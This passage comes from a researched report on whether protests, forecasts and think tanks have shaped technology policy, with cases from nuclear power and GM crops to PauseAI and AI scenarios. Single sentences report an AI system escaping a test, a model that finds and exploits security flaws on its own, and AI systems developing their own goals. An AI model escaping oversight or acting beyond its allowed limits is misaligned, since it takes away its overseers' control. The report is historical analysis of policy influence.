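| More than 5,000 people, not 500 | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| One shared demand | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Calm behaviour | no clear effect | +0.38 | no clear effect |
| Further protests planned | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Size and unity were the only features of a protest that made politicians more inclined to act. Together they added about 0.8 points, a small effect compared with that of politicians' existing beliefs. The model predicts that the politicians most sympathetic to asylum seekers would rate their intention to act at 9.54 and the least sympathetic at 2.21, whatever the march looked like. However, the features had similar effects on both groups, so a protest can influence politicians who start out opposed to it.

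The experiment compared different marches with each other rather than with no march, so it doesn't measure the whole effect of protesting. It also recorded politicians' intentions straight after they watched a video, not what they later did. Still, 65% of the politicians approached took part, a very high rate for such busy people, and few other studies have tested how protest affects national politicians.

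### Nuclear power in West Germany and France

In the mid-1970s, the West German and French governments both planned to build many nuclear reactors. France carried out most of its plan and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

The German movement's most famous success came at Wyhl, a village near the French border. Milder's *The New Watch on the Rhine* describes how farmers, winegrowers, scientists and middle-class city dwellers joined to oppose a series of reactors planned along the Upper Rhine. On 18 February 1975 about 300 local people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto the building site and, according to Milder, stopped every machine within an hour. The occupation lasted nine months, and the reactor was never built.

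In *Better Active than Radioactive!*, the historian Andrew Tompkins rejects the view that Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and France a weak one. In 1977 tens of thousands of French protesters, joined by hundreds of West Germans, marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville, where a police grenade killed a protester. Activists and ideas crossed the border in both directions. According to a review of the book by Biess (2018), Tompkins thinks the usual contrast between German success and French failure obscures a great deal.

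If France and West Germany both had large protests, something else must explain the different outcomes. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, which compares countries across Western Europe, argues that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy. It also matters what established parties do and how open the political system is to outsiders. West German opponents could appeal to state governments and courts, and they founded a Green party that won seats in parliament. The French government was more centralised and owned the electricity company.

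This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Kolb complains in *Protest and Opportunities* that after two decades of research on political openness, scholars knew only that some features of a political system matter sometimes. He adds that comparative studies more often cover countries with strong anti-nuclear movements, such as France, Germany and Sweden, than countries with weak ones, such as Belgium and Canada. With so few weak movements in the sample, researchers cannot tell how much a movement's strength matters.

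Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power took decades and went back and forth. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, in power from 1998 to 2005, agreed to a slow phase-out. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government let the reactors run for longer, which was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, there were huge protests, the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections, and she reversed her policy within months.

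Fukushima was a focusing event, but French voters saw the same accident and their government kept its reactors. (Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, used the Chernobyl disaster for a similar comparison of protest in four countries.) Germany differed because opponents of nuclear power had spent more than 30 years building organisations and a party that could take votes from Merkel. An interviewee in The Progressive says that determined citizen-led movements "can bring down whole industries". The German case supports this, provided that the movement also has a political party and an accident occurs. A smaller example is the French reactor at Creys-Malville, which opened despite protests but which the government decided to close in 1997, soon after the French Greens entered office.

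### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the mid-1990s companies such as Monsanto expected to sell genetically modified (GM) seeds in Europe as they did in the United States, and European regulators had begun to approve them. By 1999 European governments had stopped approving new GM crops. Public opinion turned within about three years, although nobody had shown that the crops harmed anyone.

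Two events unrelated to GM crops helped the campaigners. In 1996, after years of telling people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected some of them. This damaged trust in food regulators. The following year, scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which made biotechnology seem unsettling. Environmental groups had opposed genetic engineering since the 1980s, so they were already organised when the public became receptive. They allied with farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations, and talked less about risk than about the injustice of a few companies controlling food.

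Europeans might have distrusted GM food after the beef scandal even without a campaign, but campaigners probably deserve substantial credit for linking the two, because the scandal itself gave people no reason to single out GM crops. Campaigners also had allies in government, as Greens had joined the governments of France and Germany by 1998. Wouters and Walgrave note that research on social movements treats powerful allies as an important condition of success, perhaps the most important one.

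The informal moratorium ended in 2004, but most of its effect has lasted. European farmers grow only one GM crop, on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million hectares of GM crops in the United States. The campaign changed what European farmers plant, but it did not stop companies elsewhere from developing GM crops or Europe from importing them, mostly for animal feed.

### The nuclear freeze

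In the early 1980s the Reagan administration planned a large build-up of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying them. It collected several million signatures, won referendums in nine states and persuaded the House of Representatives to pass a non-binding resolution.

Reagan at first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, but later told the protesters, "I'm with you." In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. This remark is good evidence that public pressure affected his thinking, because he made it in private, where he had no need to please the protesters.

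The two superpowers never agreed to a freeze. American missiles arrived in Western Europe in late 1983, despite enormous protests there. The treaty that removed them came in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power and changed Soviet policy. Reagan also had his own reasons for disliking nuclear weapons. There is a fairly strong case that the campaign changed Reagan's stated position, but a much weaker one that it brought about the treaty, which would probably not have happened without Gorbachev.

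Kolb lists Jeffrey Knopf's work on protest and arms control among the few studies that explain how a movement's activities led to a change in policy, rather than just showing that the two occurred together. Without such an explanation, it remains possible that fear of war caused both the nuclear freeze campaign and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew.

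### The balloon that never flew

Some scientists want to study whether reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth. From 2017, a Harvard team planned to release a small quantity of particles from a balloon in an experiment called SCoPEx. The team intended to test the equipment in northern Sweden first, without releasing any particles. In February 2021, Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, published a letter demanding that the team cancel the project. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harvard abandoned the experiment in 2024.

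The timing makes this the clearest case of the four, although the committee's job was to consider such objections and it might have raised them on its own. Timing alone can mislead, as a British experiment called SPICE shows. Its organisers postponed it in September 2011, and a letter against it, which more than 50 groups eventually signed, came out later the same day. Some of the engineers had also applied for a patent, which created a conflict of interest. Jack Stilgoe, a scholar who followed the project, emphasises that the team itself decided to cancel it.

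Both teams worked at universities, which depend on their reputations and had no revenue to lose. An American start-up called Make Sunsets has since released small amounts of sulphur from balloons and sold "cooling credits". In 2025, a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments. The protesters ended one project and discouraged others for about a decade, but they did not end the research.

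### Harrison's estimates

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests, surveyed cases like these to see whether protest could slow the development of AI. He was responding to *The Coming Wave*, in which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity always spread eventually. Harrison argued that even a short delay could matter. He also thought electricity was a poor comparison, because individual inventors had developed it, while large companies were competing to develop AI amid a geopolitical rivalry. He instead looked for technologies that had powerful commercial or military backers and whose opponents feared a catastrophe.

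Harrison spent two to four hours reading about most of his cases, though he studied GM crops in more depth. He then estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of each outcome:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tougher British climate policy in 2019 | 40–70 |
| End of the Harvard balloon experiment | 30–60 |
| European halt to new GM crops | 30–50 |
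| Reagan's move towards arms control | 20–40 |
| End of the British balloon experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

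These are one person's judgements. Harrison at first treated each outcome as certain once people had protested, but he corrected the definition after a reader objected.

The limited reading also shows in Harrison's dates and estimates. He dates the Swedish letter to February 2022, but writes that the committee responded by delaying the flight until 2022. His 70-percentage-point estimate of protest's effect on British climate policy looks too high, because it implies that the chance without protest was at most 30%. Ministers had already asked their official advisers about a net-zero target in October 2018, before the protest group Extinction Rebellion held its first mass demonstrations.

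Harrison also chose cases in which protesters had demanded restraint of a technology and somebody did restrain it, so failed protests are missing. One reader saw a bias in the other direction, because when a protest succeeds early, people may later forget it and assume that the technology was never viable.

The ranking of his estimates is more trustworthy than the numbers. The effects are mostly larger where a single institution could decide quickly, as at Harvard, and smaller where many governments had to agree. This pattern fits the evidence from the individual cases and is discouraging for people who want a worldwide pause on AI.

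### How similar is AI?

The most obvious difference is AI's **military and commercial value**. One of Harrison's critics argued that no earlier movement had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments considered so important for competing with other countries. Harrison answered that energy companies stood to lose €73 billion in Germany and that Reagan's advisers had also raised national security objections. His reply is fair about the past, but he wrote it when investors valued OpenAI at about $30 billion and Anthropic at about $5 billion, and both are now worth many times more.

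The availability of alternatives matters as much as a technology's value. Germany could replace nuclear power with coal, gas or wind, and farmers could plant ordinary seeds instead of genetically modified ones. The chemical company DuPont came to support a treaty on CFCs partly because it expected to profit from selling substitutes. A company that trains frontier AI has nothing comparable to sell instead.

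The small **number of developers** is more encouraging, since a government would have few companies to regulate, as it did with CFCs, but those companies are in more than one country. Harrison considered GM crops perhaps the best comparison with AI, because they had strong commercial backing and no accident had discredited them. But European campaigners got most of what they wanted when Europe refused GM crops, even though Americans still grew them. If Europe refused frontier AI, the risks that most worry AI protesters would remain, because a dangerous system built in California could harm Europeans too.

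Winegrowers joined the protest at Wyhl because the threatened harm was local, and they could point to the vineyards that a reactor might damage. Human extinction from AI would not be local, and the harms that people already notice, such as lost jobs, are spread across whole countries. Data centres are the main exception because they affect the places where they are built.

Verification is harder for AI than for most earlier technologies. Neighbours can see a reactor, laboratories can test seeds, and analysts can count missile silos in satellite images. An outsider can see a data centre and measure the electricity it uses, but can't tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the building or its records.

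Timing also matters. Governments restricted nuclear power and CFCs after years of use, when they could study the damage. People who fear that the first superintelligent system would be uncontrollable want governments to act before it exists. Geoengineering is the closest precedent for acting that early, and its opponents faced a university. Harrison concluded that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities did much more of the research.

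### Opposition to data centres

The movement that most resembles the one at Wyhl is the opposition to data centres in many American states. Residents are fighting plans to build near their homes because of electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and AI safety is not their main concern. Like the reactor's opponents, they include people who agree on little else, and they can take their case to a local council with the power to refuse permission.

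They have had other apparent victories besides the petition in Pennsylvania. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre project, and that October Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. Both decisions changed plans, but the companies kept looking for ways to build. The Tucson developer turned to the surrounding county, and Microsoft said it would look for another site in the area.

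Because of this displacement, local opposition affects AI much less than one would expect from the number of cancelled projects. Suppose residents stop 10 out of 100 planned data centres, and companies build 8 of the 10 elsewhere in the country. The country still gets 98 of the 100, with some delay. Opponents could have a larger effect if whole states refused new data centres. In early 2026 City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, reported that more than 11 states were debating moratoriums on construction, including Democratic New York and Republican Oklahoma. Senator Bernie Sanders had also begun to call for a halt.

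The White House responded in its plan for national AI legislation. It still wanted federal law to override many state AI laws, but it said that local control over zoning should remain and acknowledged people's worries about their electricity bills. City Journal attributes these concessions to the backlash. The magazine supports building more data centres and argues that the administration conceded too little too late, so it has no obvious reason to overstate the opponents' influence. The zoning concession was a change in stated position, and it protects the power that local opponents have used most effectively.

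AI safety campaigners can't assume this movement shares their goals. A company could satisfy many residents by paying for its own power supply and using less water, and still train the same model.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and the hunger strikes

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants an international agreement to stop training the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. It holds legal demonstrations and lobbies politicians. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest.

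In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a member of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop trying to build more powerful AI. He continued for about a month. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also fasted that September, outside Google DeepMind in London, but made a narrower request. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did the same.

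The London request was cleverly designed, because a conditional promise wouldn't constrain DeepMind unless its rivals agreed. Journalists in several countries covered the strikes, but neither company accepted the demands while the strikes lasted. In January 2026, an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. His answer was close to what the strikers wanted, but he had expressed sympathy for a slower, more cooperative approach before, and he was answering a journalist's question rather than announcing a policy.

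By late 2026 the leading companies were still releasing more capable models, and no government had agreed to a pause. Street protest played no obvious part in the British superintelligence bill, which came from ControlAI's work inside Parliament.

Research on protest offers some reasons for this. PauseAI's largest march drew about 300 people, fewer than the small version of the march that Wouters and Walgrave showed to politicians. The movement is also divided over whether to seek a temporary pause or a permanent ban, and unity was one of the two features that made politicians more willing to act. Its members cannot withhold labour from the companies, unlike the Google employees who have protested against their employer's military work.

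These are problems of a young movement. Opponents of GM crops also had little influence for years before events made the public receptive. Harrison found that earlier movements gained most from such events when they already had organisations that could recruit new supporters. The Tea Party study also supports building such organisations, since the rallies had lasting effects where attendees kept working together. The number of PauseAI's local groups that stay active between marches may therefore measure its progress better than the size of the marches.

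## Have futurists and think tanks changed official plans, and did the changes last?

Futurists and think tanks try to change official plans by publishing forecasts and proposals rather than by holding protests. Because publications and government decisions both have dates, researchers can trace an idea from one to the other and see which parts officials kept. Forecasts about natural resources, nanotechnology and asteroids have had more than 25 years to influence governments, while forecasts about advanced AI have had at most a few years.

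### From *The Limits to Growth* to Global 2000

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, executives and officials. *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model of the world that linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model, for example, industrial growth uses up the most accessible resources, so extraction takes more and more capital and leaves less for everything else. The team ran twelve scenarios into the 21st century, and eight ended in collapse, including the one in which policies stayed the same.

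*The Limits to Growth* sold more than 12 million copies. Economists attacked it within days, complaining of poor data and too little faith in human inventiveness. *The Influence of Limits to Growth and Global 2000* (Lerner, Fujikura and colleagues, 2016) examined the book's effect on American policy through a literature search and interviews with eight people from environmental groups, universities and government. One of them, a senior House committee lawyer who had worked on energy and commerce for decades, had never heard of the book until the researchers contacted him. The executive branch avoided comment on the grounds that it had no global model of its own.

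In 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered a study of the world's population, resources and environment up to 2000, to serve as "the foundation of our longer-term planning". Thirteen agencies took part in the project, called Global 2000, and linked the separate models they already used. EBSCO's history of the study lists the book *The Limits to Growth* as one of several influences, along with government commissions under Nixon and Ford. Gus Speth, who supervised the study, recalled that the book "never figured very prominently" in his discussions with the study's director. The book probably made such a study seem more worthwhile, but Carter's environmental advisers might well have proposed one without it.

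Officials wrote the first draft of Global 2000 in six months, then spent two years reviewing it, partly because White House press staff did not want more bad news before an election. The report came out in July 1980, and Carter lost that November. Ronald Reagan's administration officially rejected what it described as a call for "governmental supervision and control".

The idea of regular, coordinated projections did not last. In 1983 a congressman introduced a resolution asking the executive branch to improve its projections as Global 2000 had recommended, but the resolution did not pass. According to Speth, no government has produced comparable long-term global projections since.

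Some narrower results of the Global 2000 study lasted. Speth founded the World Resources Institute to turn the study's findings into policy, and the institute taught members of Congress and their staff about long-term environmental trends. Representative Howard Wolpe drew on the study when he created the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, which made it national policy to reduce pollution at its source. The act is binding and has a fairly clear link to the study, but it came ten years later and fell far short of the change in economic policy that the study's supporters wanted.

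The evidence for a larger influence comes mainly from people with reasons to exaggerate it. Most of those interviewed were environmentalists, and Speth was judging his own project. Moore (1985), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained in *Half-Truths and Consequences* that Global 2000 was still influencing policy after four years of Reagan. Heritage wanted its readers to oppose the report, so it also benefited from making the report sound powerful.

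Both studies also suffered because readers mistook their projections for predictions. The MIT team had described what would happen if policies did not change, but many people remembered it as forecasting collapse by 2000. The biologist Paul Ehrlich added to the damage by using the book's projections to predict resource prices, which did not rise as he expected.

### Nanotechnology without the molecular machines

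In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which described molecule-sized machines that would build products atom by atom. He expected them to transform manufacturing and medicine, and warned that they could become weapons. The same year he co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for the technology, and in 1992 he testified at a Senate hearing chaired by Al Gore.

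The government programme that followed grew out of meetings between civil servants. According to the National Academies' *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, staff from several agencies began meeting in November 1996 to compare their research on very small structures. In 1998 the group became an official White House working group, and in January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. It has lasted through several changes of government and received billions of dollars.

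When The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, reviewed the programme some years later, none of that research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. The money had paid for research on materials, electronics and other subjects that were expected to produce results sooner. An earlier version of the 2003 bill that put the initiative into law called for a study of whether Drexler's ideas were feasible. Legislators removed the study, and Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, blamed "entrenched interests" in a comment for Nanotechnology Now. In 2006 a National Research Council committee recommended basic exploratory experiments, but the government did not fund those either.

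Drexler appealed directly to the president in *Dear Mr. President*, arguing that policymakers did not need to defer to "narrow technical experts" and should make molecular machines a central priority of the initiative. But those experts would receive and distribute the money. One of the most prominent, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, argued that Drexler's machines could not work. Many supporters of the initiative also wanted to distance it from frightening stories about machines that copied themselves without limit.

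People still disagree about whether they excluded Drexler out of self-interest or scientific judgement. If his machines were impossible, leaving them out was good planning. But a few inexpensive experiments could have helped settle whether they were possible, which makes the refusal to fund such experiments harder to defend.

Drexler did much to make nanotechnology famous, and the excitement may have increased its budget. But the agencies already had research programmes to coordinate, so they would probably have created something similar without him, perhaps under a less exciting name. The government adopted the word he had popularised but gave it a different meaning. About 30 years after Foresight's founding, its *A brief history of nanotechnology* reported that an office in the Department of Energy was promoting atomically precise manufacturing, which is much closer to what he had proposed.

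### Why the asteroid campaign succeeded

Astronomers who warned about asteroids had the clearest success of the three. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. The theory made scientists take the present danger more seriously, and Congress asked NASA how to find dangerous asteroids faster. In 1992 a NASA group proposed an international network of six telescopes in *The Spaceguard Survey*. The network would have cut the time to find nearly all the large asteroids that cross Earth's orbit from several centuries to about 25 years. The telescopes would have cost about $50 million, plus $10 million to $15 million a year to run, but nobody built the network.

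In July 1994, the same week that astronomers watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter, Congress asked for a plan to complete the search for nearby asteroids and comets within ten years, as the NASA astronomer David Morrison (2000) recalled in *NEO News*. NASA received a plan in 1995 and effectively rejected it. The agency changed its mind only in 1998, after several television documentaries and a false alarm about an approaching asteroid. It raised the search budget to about $3.5 million a year and promised Congress that within ten years it would find 90% of nearby asteroids and comets more than a kilometre wide.

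The collision with Jupiter was a focusing event, but it did not change NASA's plans by itself. That took astronomers four more years, and they already had a detailed proposal when attention returned. NASA also saved money by adapting little-used telescopes. It reached the goal at the end of 2010, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. That was more than two years late but five years earlier than one astronomer had estimated from the rate of discovery in 2000.

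Congress then set a harder target in a 2005 law, which told NASA to find 90% of nearby objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The law was named after George Brown, a California congressman who had died in 1999. *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison, 1999) called him the search's strongest supporter in Congress. But the National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* pointed out that neither Congress nor the White House had sought new money for the search, so NASA had to take funds from other programmes.

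NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. It had found about 24% of these objects by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At that pace, it was finding

(45 − 24) ÷ 10.6 years ≈ 2 percentage points a year

and would need about 23 more years to reach 90%. Even that may be optimistic, because the objects that remain are often the hardest to see from the ground. In ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), Bruce Betts of The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, blames the delay mainly on a lack of sufficiently sensitive telescopes.

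NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, that should complete the search within 10 to 12 years of starting work. Funding problems raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028. In October 2026, NASA was still preparing the spacecraft and had just finished its sunshade (NASA, 2026).

The law has nevertheless had an effect, partly because auditors could measure NASA against it. In 2014 the inspector general recommended a formal asteroid programme, and officials used that recommendation to justify creating a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In 2020 he recommended that NASA seek the money to meet the 2005 target, and NASA later committed funds to NEO Surveyor. In May 2025, however, only one full-time civil servant was overseeing the coordination office.

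Astronomers had several advantages that most campaigners lack. No company loses money when NASA finds an asteroid, so the campaign faced no industry opposition. The first search cost little. Astronomers can calculate orbits decades ahead and estimate how many objects they have not yet found, so Congress could write a numerical target into law. Many of the campaigners worked for NASA or depended on its grants, so officials already knew and trusted them. The public also supports the work. Six in ten Americans consider monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA, compared with 12% for sending people to the Moon, according to The Space Review.

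Campaigners concerned with advanced AI have hardly any of these advantages. Even with all of them, astronomers waited 18 years after the Alvarez theory for NASA's first asteroid search goal. NASA has still not met the second goal, which became law 21 years ago.

### Who in government read the AI scenarios?

Three recent works were meant to make officials take superintelligence seriously. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI could match human experts by about 2027. He predicted that the American government would eventually take charge of developing superintelligence, in an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project.

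In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence. This closely resembles Aschenbrenner's idea, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the commission took it from him. People had compared AI to the Manhattan Project for years, and a commission created to study competition with China had its own reasons to like the comparison. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the development of advanced AI to private companies.

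*AI 2027* was published in April 2025. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it was getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, and worried that China would carry on if the United States stopped.

Some readers of *AI 2027* took this answer to mean that the scenario had failed, because Vance still thought about AI as a race with China. Others thought it had achieved a lot by getting a vice president to discuss a pause at all, when concern about China had dominated American technology policy for a decade. Both groups may be right about what Vance said, but an interview only shows his stated position.

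The action plan came out two months later and shows no obvious sign of the scenario's influence. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, it was "not an exercise in vague future modelling" and declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. In 2026 Vance did hold a call about AI safety with the heads of leading technology companies. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* says the trigger was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws by itself. Reading *AI 2027* might have made Vance quicker to recognise the danger, but nobody outside his office can check this.

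Officials would have struggled to carry out *AI 2027* in any case, because it described what might happen without setting out a policy. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by the same writers, acknowledged this and announced a second scenario, with a policy playbook, about how the US government should act. It proposed testing each policy by trying to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. If the story keeps running into difficulties, the policy probably needs more work. Lawfare, in an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, described the later scenario as one in which the United States and China become very open about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

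Other groups used the first scenario to support their own demands. In *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, the Center for AI Policy argued that the government had to address AI's risks whether superintelligence was one year away or ten. This argument doesn't depend on a date, which is sensible after what happened to *The Limits to Growth*.

The clearest link to a proposed law comes from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held it up at a hearing and recommended it. He also wrote a bill in consultation with Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, according to *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, published by Sherman's office. The bill would fund research on how to detect and prevent AI systems that develop their own goals, and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

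Sherman was already warning about AI in a 2007 speech, so the book almost certainly did not prompt his concern. It is more likely to have influenced the bill's content and timing. The bill is much more modest than the book's proposal for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Sherman's own office considers even a temporary pause unlikely.

The book's other supporters include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security. Their praise makes the argument more respectable, but neither held office when the book came out.

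Members of Congress also get their ideas about AI from other sources. At a June 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced the danger of rogue AI with a clip from the 1999 film *The Matrix*. When George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan proposed a bipartisan bill to monitor AI systems that can improve themselves, Whitesides's office cited an AI system's escape from a test the month before. No adopted plan is linked to any of the three works as clearly as Sherman's bill is to the book.

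### A think tank's record of its own influence

Some think tanks try to document their own influence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation founded in 2019 that works on extreme risks, publishes accounts of its impact on policy, citing British government work on resilience, biological security and AI.

*Future Proof*, published in June 2021 by the centre's founders and the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed, among many other things, that the government appoint a chief risk officer. In December 2022 the government's new resilience framework created a similar job, head of resilience. The timing and the similarity are consistent with the report having influenced the decision.

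A House of Lords committee had also called for a chief risk officer in December 2021, and the Covid-19 pandemic had just shown how badly prepared the government was. The centre's advice may have influenced the committee, the government or both, or it may have made little difference because ministers already wanted the reform.

A think tank that makes 100 sensible recommendations will see some of them adopted even if no official reads its work. It would provide much better evidence of its influence if it published every recommendation in advance, recorded which ones the government rejected, and asked outsiders to judge which of the others were likely to be adopted anyway. Small changes would also deserve attention, because a think tank can improve a plan that officials would have made without it.

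### Institutions that represent the future

Some governments have created institutions for long-term thinking so that it would depend less on individual campaigns. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, called for government centres of AI foresight whose work would be protected from political turnover. Earlier institutions have been difficult to protect in this way.

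The US Congress created the **Office of Technology Assessment** in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technologies. The office produced about 750 studies. One covered global models like those behind *The Limits to Growth* and included a chapter on government foresight. The office's board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. But after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut spending, they stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year. It closed in September 1995. Critics said its reports took too long and other bodies could do the work.

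**Israel's commissioner for future generations** had more direct influence. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created the post in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from ministries and could delay a bill by asking for time to give an opinion on it. Some members resented the interference and the cost. The Knesset did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the post.

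**Hungary's ombudsman for future generations**, Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008. He investigated complaints, mostly about the environment, and could challenge official decisions that threatened serious damage. Viktor Orbán's government later used its two-thirds majority to write a new constitution. From 2012 it merged Hungary's ombudsmen into one office and reduced the representative of future generations to a deputy with much less independence. The merger affected every ombudsman, so it does not show that Orbán wanted to get rid of this one in particular.

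**Finland's Committee for the Future** has existed since 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are MPs from different parties, and it rarely handles legislation. Once in each parliamentary term, the government publishes a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. This gives Finland a reliable procedure for discussing the future, but ministers do not have to fund anything the committee recommends.

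Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 went further by obliging public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, set objectives and report on their progress. A commissioner advises them and can review their work, but cannot overrule them. The best-known test came in 2019, when First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled a planned motorway, costing about £1.4 billion, that the commissioner had opposed. He said the government could not afford it, and that he would have rejected it on environmental grounds even if it could. The Act may have given those grounds more weight, but the cost alone would have stopped the road.

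The Welsh law also requires formal evaluation. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies were applying the Act to particular projects but had to do much more to change how they worked. The auditor's second report, in 2025, found that the Act had made a difference in places but had not produced the change across the whole public sector that legislators intended. Residents have little power to speed this up. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let opponents of a school closure rely on the Act, because she considered its duties too general for a court to enforce.

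| Institution | Legal basis | Budget | Power to delay others | Political support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US technology office | Law | About $22 million, voted yearly | None | Board split equally between parties | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| Israeli commissioner | Law | Small office within parliament | Could ask for time to examine bills | Weak among later members | Ended in 2006 |
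| Hungarian ombudsman | Law, then constitution | Own staff until 2012 | Could challenge official decisions | Elected by two-thirds of parliament | Downgraded in 2012 |
| Finnish committee | Parliament's rules | Part of parliament's budget | None | Members from several parties | Permanent since 2000 |
| Welsh commissioner | Law | About £1.5 million, set by the government | None, but can review and recommend | Mainly Labour | Still in place after ten years |

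A legal basis was not enough to preserve any of these institutions. Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, but it stopped funding the office, which could then no longer pay staff. Hungary's new constitution mentions future generations, but their representative has less power than before. A law still offers more protection than an executive order, which a new president can cancel on the first day in office, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI.

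Congress closed the American technology office even though the parties were equally represented on it. Finland's committee may be safer because its members are ordinary MPs, who would be abolishing their own committee, whereas members of Congress lost only a source of advice. Wales has not shown whether its arrangements would survive a change of ruling party, since Labour passed the Act and led every Welsh government for the next ten years.

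The two institutions that could delay decisions both lost their independence within about five years. Five such different cases cannot show that this power was the reason, and the American office closed without having it. The explanation is plausible, though, because a commissioner who delays a bill annoys the politicians who decide whether the post continues. They can more easily tolerate an institution that never delays anything, although it is also easier to ignore.

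NASA's asteroid search suggests a way to reduce this conflict. The 2005 law set a target that an auditor could check, but gave nobody the power to stop another agency's work. The auditor kept checking progress toward the target until NASA paid for a telescope. Governments that want to use the same method for AI would first have to agree on a measurable target.

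## Did campaigns bring about the first AI safety institutes and laws?

In early 2023, neither Britain nor the United States had a public body that tested advanced AI for dangers, or a law aimed at the most capable models. Within three years, both countries had testing institutes, and California and New York had such laws. Campaigners had asked for measures like these. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had also made politicians pay attention to AI, companies were lobbying, and governments were competing to lead in AI. Dates, drafts and the accounts of people involved help separate the campaigns' influence from these other causes.

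### Britain's turn in 2023

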